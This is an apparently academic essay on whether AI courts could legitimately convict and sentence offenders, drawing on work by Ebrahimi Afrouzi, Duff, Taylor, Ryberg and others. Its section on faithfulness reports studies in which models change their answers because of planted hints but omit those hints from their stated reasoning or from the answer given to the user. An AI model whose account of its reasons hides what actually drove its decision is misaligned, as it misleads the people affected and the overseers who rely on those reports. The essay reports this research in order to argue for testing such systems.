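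The judges may have concealed their sympathy or been unaware of it. People are unaware of some influences on them. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Volokh thinks judges are in much the same situation when they decide whether to believe a witness, because they have a reaction and then offer an explanation they hope will persuade.

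Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judgments also lack a normative basis, this objection counts against human courts and doesn't support AI ones. He adds that we can be certain that the reasons an AI judge gives played no part in its decision, whereas we only suspect this of a human judge.

His low standard makes his view easier to defend against these experiments. Judges who let sympathy sway them in a difficult appeal may still have consulted the law, and a magistrate who fines a speeding driver usually does so because the driver broke the limit. The experiments show that a defendant cannot safely assume that a human judge's written reasons are what decided his case, but they don't show that judges never act on legal reasons.

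### Whether "correlation" is the right description

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's certainty about AI judges rests on a general account of what AI does. He thinks we are speaking metaphorically when we say that an AI system decides something, and that it really predicts what humans would regard as correct. His example is a filter that flags hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag.

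Many AI systems predict what people would decide, but not all do. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it was not predicting which moves humans would approve of. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Even GPT-4o, which did learn from human writing, was not simply predicting what the federal judges would do in the war crimes case, because it followed precedent where they followed their sympathies.

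Ebrahimi Afrouzi could drop the claim about predicting humans and keep the claim about correlations, since AlphaGo Zero relied on correlations between positions and wins. But whether "correlation" is a complete description depends on the level at which we describe the system. He makes a similar point in defense of human judges. To the objection that a judge's decision is only neurons firing, he answers that this is the wrong level of description, because normative reasoning takes place in conscious thought. He says that neurons correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and that the statistics are already the higher level.

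Recent language models may have a level of reasoning above the statistics. Before answering, they can write out an argument, look for objections and revise it. Suppose a model proposes a longer prison sentence for the robber because he carried a weapon, then finds that the statute does not count toy guns like his as weapons, and shortens the sentence. A statistical calculation produced every word of this, much as neurons produce every word a judge writes. But if the model shortened the sentence because of what it wrote about toy guns, the statute's exclusion of them explains the change better than a list of correlations does.

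Ebrahimi Afrouzi also replies that algorithms reduce to the processes in their circuits, while normative reasoning does not reduce to brain activity. He says this is widely agreed, but it fits badly with his statement that he assumes nothing about how brains work. He could also say that a model treats the statute as one more pattern and never as a rule it ought to obey. That may be true, but it is a claim about what treating something as a rule requires, and the model's use of correlations does not establish it.

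### Whether models' written reasoning is faithful

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions. This suggests that the model's answers to the easier questions were in effect determined before it wrote any reasoning.

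Another method is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers or a line of code that gave the answer away. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

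Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the problem is not confined to those two. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports unfaithful reasoning across several families of models, with large differences between them. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. Models also often acknowledged a hint in their private working but left it out of the answer they gave to the user, and several hardly ever mentioned it in the answer. Together, these findings are worrying for a court, because a prosecutor's confident recommendation is a kind of social pressure and a defendant would normally read only the final opinion.

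Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, although the same Claude model looked very unreliable on the test with planted hints.

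The difficulty of the task may explain some of the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without reasoning through it, models nearly always wrote out that reasoning. A model probably cannot work out a complex fraud without writing down most of what matters, but a defendant's surname could easily influence it without being mentioned. Its opinion would then reveal least about the simple prejudices that a defendant has most reason to fear, just as the human judges' opinions revealed little about the influence of sympathy.

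### Judge Mann's coin

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that even an honest and unbiased human judge will sometimes give reasons that differ from the operative ones, meaning those that actually led to the decision. Cox calls an explanation "aligned" when the two match. Critics of AI judges want aligned explanations so that people can challenge decisions, check that courts treat like cases alike and work out what to do in future. They say that AI cannot supply them, because its workings are too complex to follow or depend on factors that make no intuitive sense. Cox does not dispute this, but denies that human judges do any better in hard cases.

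The cause is normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if all the facts were known. Cox's example is a civil case. Turner hacks into a driverless car that is careering towards a crowded junction and makes it swerve. This saves the crowd but injures a cyclist called Primo, who sues. Judge Hugh Mann thinks two views of the law are equally likely to be right. One is that Turner must pay, because Primo's body was used as a mere means of saving others. The other is that Turner owes nothing, because acting to protect the public is a complete defence. But on both views, the case is not close, and deciding it wrongly, or for the wrong reasons, would be an obvious and serious mistake.

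Cox argues that Mann may rationally toss a coin. The coin comes down in favour of Turner, and Mann has to decide whether to say so in his opinion.

| Ruling | If Turner must pay | If Turner has a complete defence |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo, giving legal reasons | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, giving legal reasons | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, admitting the coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

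An opinion that admitted the coin toss would be wrong on either view, because both deny that the case is a toss-up. Mann does better to write an opinion for Turner on legal grounds, which has an even chance of being right, so he leaves out the coin toss even though it decided the case. Cox thinks the same problem arises when a judge breaks the tie by asking who can better bear the loss, or when one view is more likely than the other and the judge weighs the probabilities against the stakes. If a conscientious judge would not give an aligned explanation in such cases, an AI judge's inability to give one is no reason to prefer the human.

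This seems right, but criminal courts can admit doubt in ways that Judge Mann cannot. A judge who is unsure whether the defendant committed the robbery must acquit, and can give that doubt as the reason. Many courts also read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and can cite the ambiguity as their reason. Mann's problem is more likely to arise at sentencing. A judge torn between a theory of punishment that implies two years and one that implies six might settle on four and be reluctant to write that she chose the midpoint.

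Mann's coin toss is also less troubling than a hidden prejudice. He used it only to choose between two outcomes that he had legal grounds to take seriously, and it gave both parties the same chance. A judge who secretly decides by accent relies on something that no plausible view of the law permits. Mann tossed the coin because he thought two views of the law were equally likely to be right, so his decision had a normative basis. Cox's example is therefore compatible with Ebrahimi Afrouzi's requirement, but it counts against the much stronger requirement that judges disclose everything that produced a decision.

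### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics demand more openness from AI than they have ever demanded from people. An official who refuses someone bail might say that the defendant has absconded twice before, and nobody asks what happened in the official's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should come with the same sort of explanation. They rely on Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that we can describe even a thermostat in this way, so being able to describe a machine like this does not show that it decides for reasons.

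In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument, arguing that the concern is about the different way in which AI is opaque and does not assume that humans are transparent. The second premise is doubtful in any case. A patient who complains that a hospital should be cleaner is not mistaken merely because another hospital is equally dirty.

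The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that certain situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are at least two good reasons to ask more of an AI court. A hidden prejudice in a system that decides cases for a whole country would affect far more people than a single judge's would. An AI court is also much easier to test, because testers can rerun a case with only the defendant's name changed, while a judge would remember the first hearing.

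These are good reasons to test an AI court thoroughly before appointing it, and to keep testing it afterwards. They don't show that a defendant is worse off with an AI court whose explanations are only as good as a human judge's. In the stipulated case, the human court doesn't meet the higher standard of explanation either, and keeping it until the AI does would mean more wrongful convictions.

### The requirement that survives

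The relevant facts and rules should control the outcome, forbidden considerations should not affect it, and the published reasons should identify what made the difference accurately enough for the defendant to challenge it. This requirement is more defensible than asking for either a persuasive opinion or complete disclosure. A judge who decides on the basis of someone's accent can still write a persuasive opinion, and human judges often don't know everything that influenced them and may sometimes be rational to leave part of it out.

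The robber's four-year sentence might meet this requirement. Suppose the AI court gives his carrying a gun as its reason for adding a year. The sentence should then fall to three years if an investigator removes the gun from the file, but stay at four if the investigator changes only his name or accent. If it does, the robber would know that he could appeal by showing that the gun was a toy. An AI court could pass such tests, and people could check whether it does more easily than they could check a human judge. But the research on faithfulness suggests that a court should not trust a model's own account of its reasons without running these tests.

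This version of the requirement therefore does not favor human judges as such. Even the Martian could meet it, since the judge whose decisions the Martian predicts would have given a shorter sentence for a toy gun. Someone who still thinks Tom may laugh at the Martian's order must want the court to act on a rule because the court accepts it as binding. That would be a more demanding requirement than Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, which a tyrant acting on a whim can meet, and it would need a separate argument for why defendants are entitled to it.

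## Condemning the offender

Critics may still think something is missing from the robber's four-year sentence even if it rests on sound evidence and on reasons that actually determined it. A criminal court also condemns an offender by telling him in public that he did wrong, which a refused refund or a higher tax bill does not do. If an AI court cannot condemn anyone, that would explain why someone might accept a computer's tax assessment but object to its verdict in a robbery trial.

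### What a court tells an offender

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that condemnation separates punishment from a mere penalty. A parking ticket and a fine for theft may cost the same, but only the fine expresses disapproval of what the person did. As Igor Primoratz explains in *Punishment as Language*, Feinberg was correcting a definition that philosophers had generally accepted since the 1950s. It defined punishment as hard treatment that a legal authority intentionally inflicts on someone who has broken a legal rule, so a parking ticket counted as punishment too.

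Feinberg thought condemnation was useful in several ways. When a pilot fires on a foreign aircraft without orders, his government disavows the attack by punishing him. A state that leaves a kind of killing unpunished seems to condone it. Punishing the guilty person also clears the other suspects.

The philosopher Duff, in *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, is more interested in the trial. He distinguishes expressing condemnation, which needs no reply, from communicating it, which seeks one. A trial calls the accused to answer a charge. If the prosecution proves it, he must answer for what he did, by offering a justification or excuse or by accepting the conviction and its censure. The court hopes that he will come to see his guilt. In a 2025 interview with the Greek journal The Art of Crime, Duff and Sandra Marshall name two essential features of criminal law, the rules that define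 public wrongs and the trial that calls people to account for committing them, and do not include punishment.

Duff thinks a court owes condemnation to both the robber and the shop assistant he threatened. Her complaint is the more obvious one, because a state that merely processes the robber has not acknowledged that he wronged her. It sounds odd for the robber to complain that nobody condemned him, but in Duff's view a court that calls him to account treats him as a responsible citizen and not just as a danger to contain.

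Duff also contrasts damages with apologies. A civil court can take damages straight from someone's bank account, because what matters is that he bears the cost. It can't take an apology from him in the same way, because an apology has to come from the person who owes it. Opponents of AI courts need to show that condemnation is like an apology in this respect. If it is more like damages, a machine could deliver it as long as the right person received the right amount.

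Some theorists doubt that courts should condemn people, or that condemnation can justify punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) reports the objection that a formal conviction could convey censure without any prison term. It also describes the work of Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard, who think that angry blame has contributed to harsh sentences and mass imprisonment, and who would hold offenders responsible without it. On their view, a court that sentenced people without anger might be an improvement. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, finds three problems in one of the leading theories of punishment as censure and thinks that some have no solution.

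### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In 2023 the philosopher Isaac Taylor argued that the value of condemnation limits how courts may use sentencing algorithms, even ones as good as a human judge. He imagined a Judge Judy, who weighs the relevant factors in each case and chooses the sentence herself. Her colleague Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR, which is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, and always imposes what it recommends. Taylor thinks only Judy condemns offenders, even if the two judges' sentences are identical.

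Taylor's argument is about the process of sentencing, so he does not need to show that condemnation justifies prison. If some other theory justifies prison, the court still has to choose the length of the sentence, and it can use that choice to condemn the offender without adding to his suffering. A judge who gives a robber nearly the maximum sentence because he showed no remorse conveys that his robbery was worse than most. Taylor quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that punishing an offender tells him "this is how wrong what you did was".

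According to Taylor, a sentencing process condemns only if other people can observe it and someone involved is in a position to condemn. Secret sentencing would fail because victims could not tell whether the state took their rights seriously. Joe meets the first condition because he sentences people in open court, but he is not in a position to condemn because the sentences are not attributable to him. For Taylor, an act is attributable to someone if she is its author and can be asked to answer for it. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, its biased sentences would show nothing about Joe's values. Joe could be asked why he relies on the program, but not why he gave one robber four years and another three. He cannot express a view about which robbery was worse because he never formed one.

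Although Joe could ignore the program, Taylor replies that condemnation requires control over each sentence, meaning both the power to make one's own decision and the willingness to use it. The person in control must also act for the political community, since a private individual cannot condemn on everyone's behalf. Taylor combines these requirements in a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires public agents to have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. He adapted the phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" requires more than a veto that a commander has no time to use.

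This principle leaves more room for algorithms than the story of the two judges suggests. Taylor thinks the public agents need not be judges. They could be members of a public agency who design a system that predictably gives longer sentences for crimes the community regards as worse. In his view, they would implicitly condemn the people it sentenced. He sees two main obstacles. When a system learns its own standards from data, its decisions may not count as its designers' own unless the designers can explain them. And a private company, such as the maker of COMPAS, acts for the community only if public bodies control what it builds. A government that overcame both obstacles could apparently condemn robbers even if a machine sentenced them without any judge.

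### Ryberg's reply

In a 2024 reply to Taylor, Ryberg doubts that sentencing needs to condemn offenders. Even if it does, he thinks Joe can condemn them.

By the time Joe chooses a sentence, a court has already convicted the offender. The conviction may condemn him, and so may the punishment. Ryberg says that if two years in prison conveys the censure a burglar deserves, a court that imposes two years gives him what he deserves, however it arrived at the figure. Someone who values condemnation for its effects would have to show that condemning the offender during sentencing does further good, and that this good outweighs the benefits of an algorithm, such as more uniform sentences and quicker hearings. Taylor offers no evidence of this.

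This objection is convincing if a human court has convicted the burglar and only the sentence comes from a machine. It is weaker against an AI court that both convicts and sentences him, because Ryberg would first have to show that an AI court's conviction condemns the burglar. Ryberg could argue that it does so by convention. Feinberg called punishment a "conventional device", and a convention can give an act its meaning whatever the person performing it is thinking. A longer prison term would then convey stronger censure because everyone understands it that way.

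Ryberg next considers whether a judge must have a negative attitude towards offenders to condemn them. Judges who deal with petty theft and traffic offences every day often feel little towards the people they sentence, and sometimes pity them, yet it would be strange to say that none of these offenders has been condemned. Joe may also be as indignant as Judy, because he knows what the offender did. Ryberg is right about this, but it does little to weaken Taylor's argument, because Taylor's main complaint is that Joe's sentences don't express Joe's judgment of the crime.

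Two further examples challenge that complaint by showing that a judge can condemn someone with a sentence that reflects neither her reasoning nor her values. Some countries set a fixed fine for shoplifting goods below a certain value. A judge who announces the fine has not chosen the amount, but she can surely condemn the shoplifter. Many American judges have opposed "three strikes" laws, which impose long terms for a third serious offence, but they can still condemn an offender while passing a sentence they think is too long.

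These examples are consistent with Taylor's principle, which requires only that some public agent control the sentence. Legislators are public agents, and they chose the fixed fine and the three-strikes term. The examples refute a stricter principle, that the judge must control every sentence, but Taylor himself rejects that principle as too narrow. If ProTRACTOR learned its standards from thousands of old cases, however, perhaps nobody chose the robber's four-year sentence.

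Ryberg's best argument compares condemning an offender to making a state apology. A president apologises to a minority group for the state's past misconduct and offers compensation, but a fair amount is complicated to work out, so officials leave it to an algorithm. Ryberg finds it very hard to believe that this would spoil the apology. The same should go for Joe, who condemns the offender himself and leaves the calculation to ProTRACTOR.

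The analogy holds in part, because Joe can tell the robber that he did wrong and mean it. But compensation is mainly meant to repair a loss, whereas the length of a sentence is also meant to show how serious the crime was. In a closer comparison, the algorithm would decide how grave the apology should be, including whether the president should express regret or deep shame. If the president read out the phrase it selected, the victims would still have received an apology, but they would have reason to doubt that anyone felt deeply ashamed. Similarly, Joe can make clear to the robber that robbery is wrong, but if the robber asks why his robbery was worse than his cellmate's, Joe can only pass on what the program produced.

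### When no human pronounces the sentence

In each of Ryberg's examples, a human addresses the wrongdoer or the victims, but under full delegation nobody does. The AI court finds the robber guilty, a screen displays the verdict and the four-year term, and officers take him to prison.

States already condemn people without meeting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a community uses its criminal statutes to declare certain acts wrong and to appeal morally to its members not to commit them. Conviction can be impersonal too. In 2022 the UK Parliament legislated to let people in England and Wales plead guilty to certain minor offences online and receive an automatic conviction and a standard fine, without a magistrate considering the case. Ministers proposed to begin with offences such as fishing without a licence and travelling by train without a ticket. Parliament decided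 that dodging fares is an offence and authorised a standard penalty for it, and the passenger has admitted doing it. Nothing is left for the computer to judge, so it is natural to think that the state is censuring the passenger, if only mildly.

The AI court would have much more to decide about the robber:

| What the court conveys to the robber | Who made that judgment |
|---|---|
| Robbery is a wrong that concerns the whole community | The legislature |
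| You committed this robbery | The AI court |
| Your robbery was bad enough to merit four years | The AI court, within limits that the legislature set |

Duff denies that the statute alone is enough. He argues that a community that takes wrongs seriously must respond to the ones people actually commit, as well as condemning wrongs in advance and in the abstract. Perhaps the state could do this by treating the AI court's findings as its own. When a laboratory finds a banned drug in a runner's blood, the athletics federation relies on the result to ban her, and the federation is clearly condemning her. The laboratory supplied a fact, and the federation had already decided what it thinks of people who dope. The state could rely on an AI court in the same way to establish that the defendant robbed the shop.

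The state cannot so easily adopt a view about how bad the robbery was if nobody has formed one yet. Suppose a manager sets up software to send condolences to any employee whose parent dies, with wording suited to the relationship. An employee who found out would probably think less of the letter, however well it read, because the manager had only decided in advance to offer sympathy and had never felt any about her mother. Legislators who agreed in advance to condemn each robber as severely as the system recommended would be in a similar position. They also commit themselves in advance when they appoint human judges, but a human judge who gives a robber four years usually thinks the robbery merits about four years. When an AI court imposes that sentence, there may be nobody who thinks the robbery merits it, unless the AI does.

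Duff's view of the trial raises a further problem, because someone has to receive the robber's answer. An AI court could hear his explanation, question him about it and change the sentence, even allowing for remorse. *'Responsive Penal Censure' and its Implications* (Duff, 2025) discusses Julian Roberts's proposal that censure should be "responsive" and "dynamic", so that an offender's conduct after the crime can affect how severely a court censures him. But the robber owes his apology to the shop assistant and his fellow citizens, and he has not apologised to them if only a machine hears it.

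They could attend the hearing or read the transcript, and that would solve the practical problem. Duff also remarks that when an offender makes amends through a public ritual, nobody needs to ask whether he is sincere. If a ritual apology can count without sincerity, a ritual condemnation might count even though nobody in the courtroom means it. But Duff still requires the offender to perform the ritual himself. By the same reasoning, the community might have to take some part in condemning him, if only by sending someone to do it.

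### Whether an AI could blame

If an AI could itself blame the robber, somebody or something would hold the view that his sentence expresses. Whether an AI could do so depends on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) divides theories of blame into four groups, and an AI could qualify as blaming far more easily under some than under others.

Cognitive theories of blame are the most favourable to an AI judge. They hold that to blame someone is to judge him responsible for something bad. A system that works out what the robber did, considers his excuses and rejects them might be making that judgment, if its reasoning counts as judging. The usual objection is that one can judge without blaming. A thief may judge that his partner's burglary was wrong but only admire how well he did it. The philosopher Gary Watson complained that on a purely cognitive view, people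 who blame are "mainly moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint. Many people picture an AI judge this way, but the description might also fit a tired human magistrate.

On emotional theories, blaming the robber means responding to what he did with resentment, indignation or a similar emotion. This seems to exclude a machine that feels nothing. But Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, holds that machines with artificial general intelligence can have emotions, and rejects the argument that machines cannot have them because they lack the capacity for feelings. Some defenders of emotional theories likewise allow that a person can have an emotion without feeling anything at the time, which may be how people blame Nero for burning Rome. Others would say that people no longer really blame Nero and only judge that he deserved blame. They would presumably have to say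 the same about judges who sentence shoplifters without emotion.

Conative theories hold that blame involves a desire or a change of intentions as well as a judgment. George Sher thinks that to blame the robber is to judge that he acted badly and to want him not to have done so, out of a general commitment to morality. An AI system would need something that counts as such a desire. T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means changing one's attitudes and intentions towards him because he has damaged a relationship. The shop assistant may stop trusting the robber, but an AI court that meets him for an hour barely has a relationship with him that could change. Scanlon answers a similar worry about strangers by arguing that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship with one another. His answer would extend to an AI court only if the AI were a rational agent of the right kind.

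Functional theories identify blame by its purpose, such as protesting against a wrong or communicating disapproval. If the AI court's announcement served such a purpose, it might count as blame whatever was going on inside the machine. Altehenger and Menges (2024) take a similar approach to the opposite question of whether people should blame AI systems. They argue that blaming a machine can serve important functions of blaming a human, and that this is a good pro tanto reason to do it. But a protest is normally made by somebody, so a functional theorist still has to say on whose behalf the AI court is protesting.

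Whether an AI has the authority to speak for the community matters more than whether it can blame. A tourist who hears about the robbery in court and is furious with the robber blames him on any of the four theories, but her blame does not amount to condemnation by the community. A judge who feels nothing can condemn him for the community, because her office lets her speak for it. An AI would also need that authority, even if it felt real indignation, and might not need the indignation at all. Some philosophers make the separate claim that only the robber's equal has the standing to condemn him.

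### Verdicts and sentences

Condemnation can explain only part of the unease about AI judges. In the experiment about John Smith, the fairness gap was about 0.4 points for the refund and bail decisions, where nobody condemns him, and 0.6 points for the sentence. If the other reasons for unease are the same in all three stories, the need for condemnation could account for at most about 0.2 of the 0.6 points, and even that difference may be due to chance.

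As a justification for objecting to AI courts, the argument about condemnation applies even more narrowly. It gives no reason to object when an AI court acquits, because an acquittal condemns nobody. A conviction is a formal censure, but the legislature has already decided that robbery is wrong, and the AI court mostly adds a finding of fact. The exceptions are cases that depend on a value judgment, such as whether force was reasonable. An ordinary robbery case lacks, at most, a person who accepts the finding and condemns the robber on the community's behalf.

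A legislature could supply that person without going back to the human court by allowing a conviction only when the AI court and a human court had each found the defendant guilty. If both decided as they do in the stipulated case, they would together convict at most four innocent people, because the AI court convicts only four. They would acquit between 48 and 78 guilty people, depending on how far their mistakes overlapped, compared with 48 for the human court alone. But they would spare at least twelve innocent people whom the human court alone would have convicted. Anyone who values condemnation should care about those twelve, since the human court would have publicly denounced each of them for something they did not do.

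The argument is stronger at sentencing, where the length of the term is meant to show how bad the crime was, and that may have been assessed only by a machine. AI sentencing also has fewer benefits to weigh against the argument, since only the AI court's verdicts, not its sentences, spare innocent people. Still, if a human court has already condemned the robber by convicting him, he and the shop assistant lose only a more exact statement of how wrong he was. A judge could provide that statement by reading the AI's reasons, deciding whether she agrees, and explaining to him why his robbery merits four years. If she disagrees, she must either impose a sentence she does not believe in, as judges do under three-strikes laws, or change it and make sentencing somewhat less consistent.

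## Who may judge: equality, public authority and answerability

A judge who explains the robber's sentence to him may satisfy critics who care about condemnation. Others would still object because they care about who had the power to decide his case. They think whoever decides a person's guilt should be that person's equal, get that power from the public and have to answer for using it. An AI court could rely on good evidence and good reasons and still fall short in all three ways.

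### Changing places with the defendant

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, base their case against AI judges on equality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they expect machines to outperform human experts more and more often, so they defend human judgment on a ground that does not depend on results, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could change places. A juror who convicts a robber today might face a jury herself next year. She therefore judges him knowing that she could have been in his position, and citizens govern one another through their verdicts rather than being ruled by a higher authority.

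Their main example is the criminal jury. In 1215 Magna Carta promised that no free man would go to prison except by the lawful judgment of his peers or by the law of the land. "Peers" meant people of the same rank, and British lords accused of serious crimes kept a right to trial by other lords until 1948. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson count role-reversibility among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they do not claim it is why juries arose.

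No AI system could change places with the robber, because nobody can charge it with robbery and it has no children to be separated from. The objection therefore applies even if the system is more accurate and consistent than a human judge. Unlike the argument about condemnation, it applies to verdicts as much as to sentences.

But many human judges cannot change places with the people they try. In England only a mother can commit infanticide, so no male judge could ever face the charge. A judge who is an American citizen cannot commit the crime of re-entering the United States after deportation, which federal prosecutors charge very often. A judge of sixty will never again be a fourteen-year-old in a youth court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that judges need only be liable to the criminal law in general. This is reasonable, but it makes the requirement much weaker. A judge would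 meet it by being liable for tax fraud, for example, which offers little to a fourteen-year-old defendant.

Some judges hardly meet even the weaker requirement. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London is the final court of appeal for Jamaica and several other Caribbean countries. It has heard appeals from prisoners on death row there, although most of its judges live in Britain, which abolished hanging for murder decades ago. In *Pratt and Morgan* (1993), it held that Jamaica could not execute two men it had kept under sentence of death for about fourteen years. The two men had no obvious reason to complain that their judges did not face the same penalty. Many people in the Caribbean do object to the Privy Council, and countries including Barbados and Belize have replaced it with a regional court, partly because they want judges from their own region. Their objection supports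 the link that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make between judgment and self-rule, but suggests that belonging to the community matters more than facing the same penalties.

An AI court might belong to a community in that sense. Suppose citizens vote to set one up, and it tries legislators, engineers and voters by the same rules as everyone else, so that none of them can send others before a court they would escape themselves. Hereditary judges who were exempt from the law would insult the people they tried by holding a privilege those people lacked. An AI system's inability to go to prison is not such a privilege, so its exemption does not place any citizen above the robber.

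Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the citizens who set up the court are not judging the robber. They made a decision about defendants in general, perhaps years ago, and nobody who could be in his place has considered what that would be like. That is true, but how much he loses depends on what such consideration would do for him. It might make jurors more careful not to convict innocent people, which the AI court does better, or it might make them gentler with guilty people, in which case its value lies in mercy.

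### Doubt and mercy in the jury room

Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, argues that jurors' unease helps make a verdict legitimate. She says an AI system measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also ask what kind it is. Their doubt may mean that they need to talk longer, or that the prosecution has not proved its case. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the reasonable doubt rule to medieval Christians who feared taking on a task that belonged to God. Whitman thinks requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people could share the responsibility.

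This history is awkward for her argument, since comfort for jurors does not protect defendants. An innocent woman gains nothing from the jurors' anguish if they convict her anyway. A better reason to value their unease is that it makes punishment hard on the people who impose it. Citizens who have to live with each conviction may think harder about what their community makes a crime, and a state may convict people more often if doing so troubles no one's conscience. This is plausible, but most convictions in the United States already follow guilty pleas, so no juror has to live with them.

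English and American juries can also show mercy by acquitting defendants they believe to be guilty, and prosecutors generally cannot appeal. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had sent a member of parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, even though the judge's account of the law left Ponting with practically no defence.

The stipulated case counts a merciful acquittal as an error, because it defines an accurate court as one that convicts the guilty. The human court may have acquitted some of its 48 guilty defendants out of mercy, and if so, the AI court's lower figure of 30 is not purely an improvement. But juries have also used their power to acquit the guilty to protect killers. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit the two white men who had murdered Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old. The men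 soon described the killing to a magazine for money.

A country that values mercy could keep it without the human court's extra wrongful convictions by letting a jury free anyone the AI court had convicted, but not convict anyone it had acquitted. Citizens who could be in the defendant's place would then make the final decision on whether to punish him, and at most four innocent people in the thousand would go to prison. The jury might still favour defendants of its own race, as the Mississippi jury did.

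### Appointing a court by statute

A judge gets her authority to try people from the law that created her court and from her appointment to it. Being someone's equal does not give a person that authority. The robber's neighbour is his equal, but she cannot convict him.

A case from Iceland shows that how a judge is appointed can matter even when the verdict is correct. Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson admitted driving without a valid licence and under the influence of drugs, and appealed only for a lighter sentence. One of his appeal judges was among four candidates whom the justice minister had substituted for an expert committee's choices. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this breach of the appointment rules had denied him a "tribunal established by law". His complaint resembles the robber's because he was guilty and did not have to show that another judge would have been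 more lenient.

An AI court that a minister installed without legal authority would have the same defect. A legislature could try to avoid it by creating the court through a statute, but some constitutions would prevent this. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and the US Constitution provides that federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour". The drafters had human beings in mind, so both countries would probably need to amend their constitutions. But constitutions can change, and the moral question is whether an AI court would still lack anything once every legal step was complete.

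A legislature could in one respect authorise an AI court more fully than it authorises human judges, because it could run the proposed court on ten thousand old cases and study the results before voting. It cannot know how a new human judge will treat robbers over the next twenty years. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, calls a similar benefit "transparency of options". A bail algorithm can show policymakers the trade-off between crime and detention and let them choose, whereas human judges make that trade-off case by case and nobody votes on it. But the legislature's approval would cover only the system it had tested, so engineers who changed that system without another vote would in effect be appointing a new judge.

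The criminologists Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar think that a comparison between human and AI judges should ask which can better make a legitimate sentencing decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, they respond to the legal theorist Vincent Chiao, who would compare computers with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. They agree that improving on existing courts is worthwhile, but say that we need to know the ideal to recognise an improvement. This is too strong as a general claim. As the economist Amartya Sen points out, we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. We can likewise tell that four wrongful convictions are better than sixteen without knowing what an ideal court would be like. But van Wingerden and Plesničar are right about harder comparisons. If an AI court is more accurate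 but has a weaker claim to authority, we cannot say which court is more legitimate without a view of what legitimacy consists of.

### Control over a single system

Winter is confident that AI can produce less discriminatory outcomes than human judges, and suggests that we may have a duty to use it if it does. Winter considers the threat to judicial independence the greater long-term danger. If advanced AI took over the vast majority of judicial decisions, it could weaken the separation of powers and contribute to "digital authoritarianism".

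Suppose a government wants to imprison ten journalists, and one in five of the country's judges would do what it asked. If a clerk assigns the cases at random, each journalist has a 20% chance of getting a compliant judge, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. Now suppose that a single AI court hears every case, and that the government has a 5% chance of being able to secretly alter it. Each journalist's risk falls to 5%, but the chance that the government can convict all ten rises to 5%. If it does alter the court, there may be no honest judge left to hear a complaint about the tampering.

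The problem of authority may remain in the stipulated case, even though this danger seems to be excluded because everyone knows that the AI court is accurate. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will even if he never does. Similarly, if a minister could alter the AI court overnight, defendants would depend on the minister's goodwill, however accurate the court's verdicts had been.

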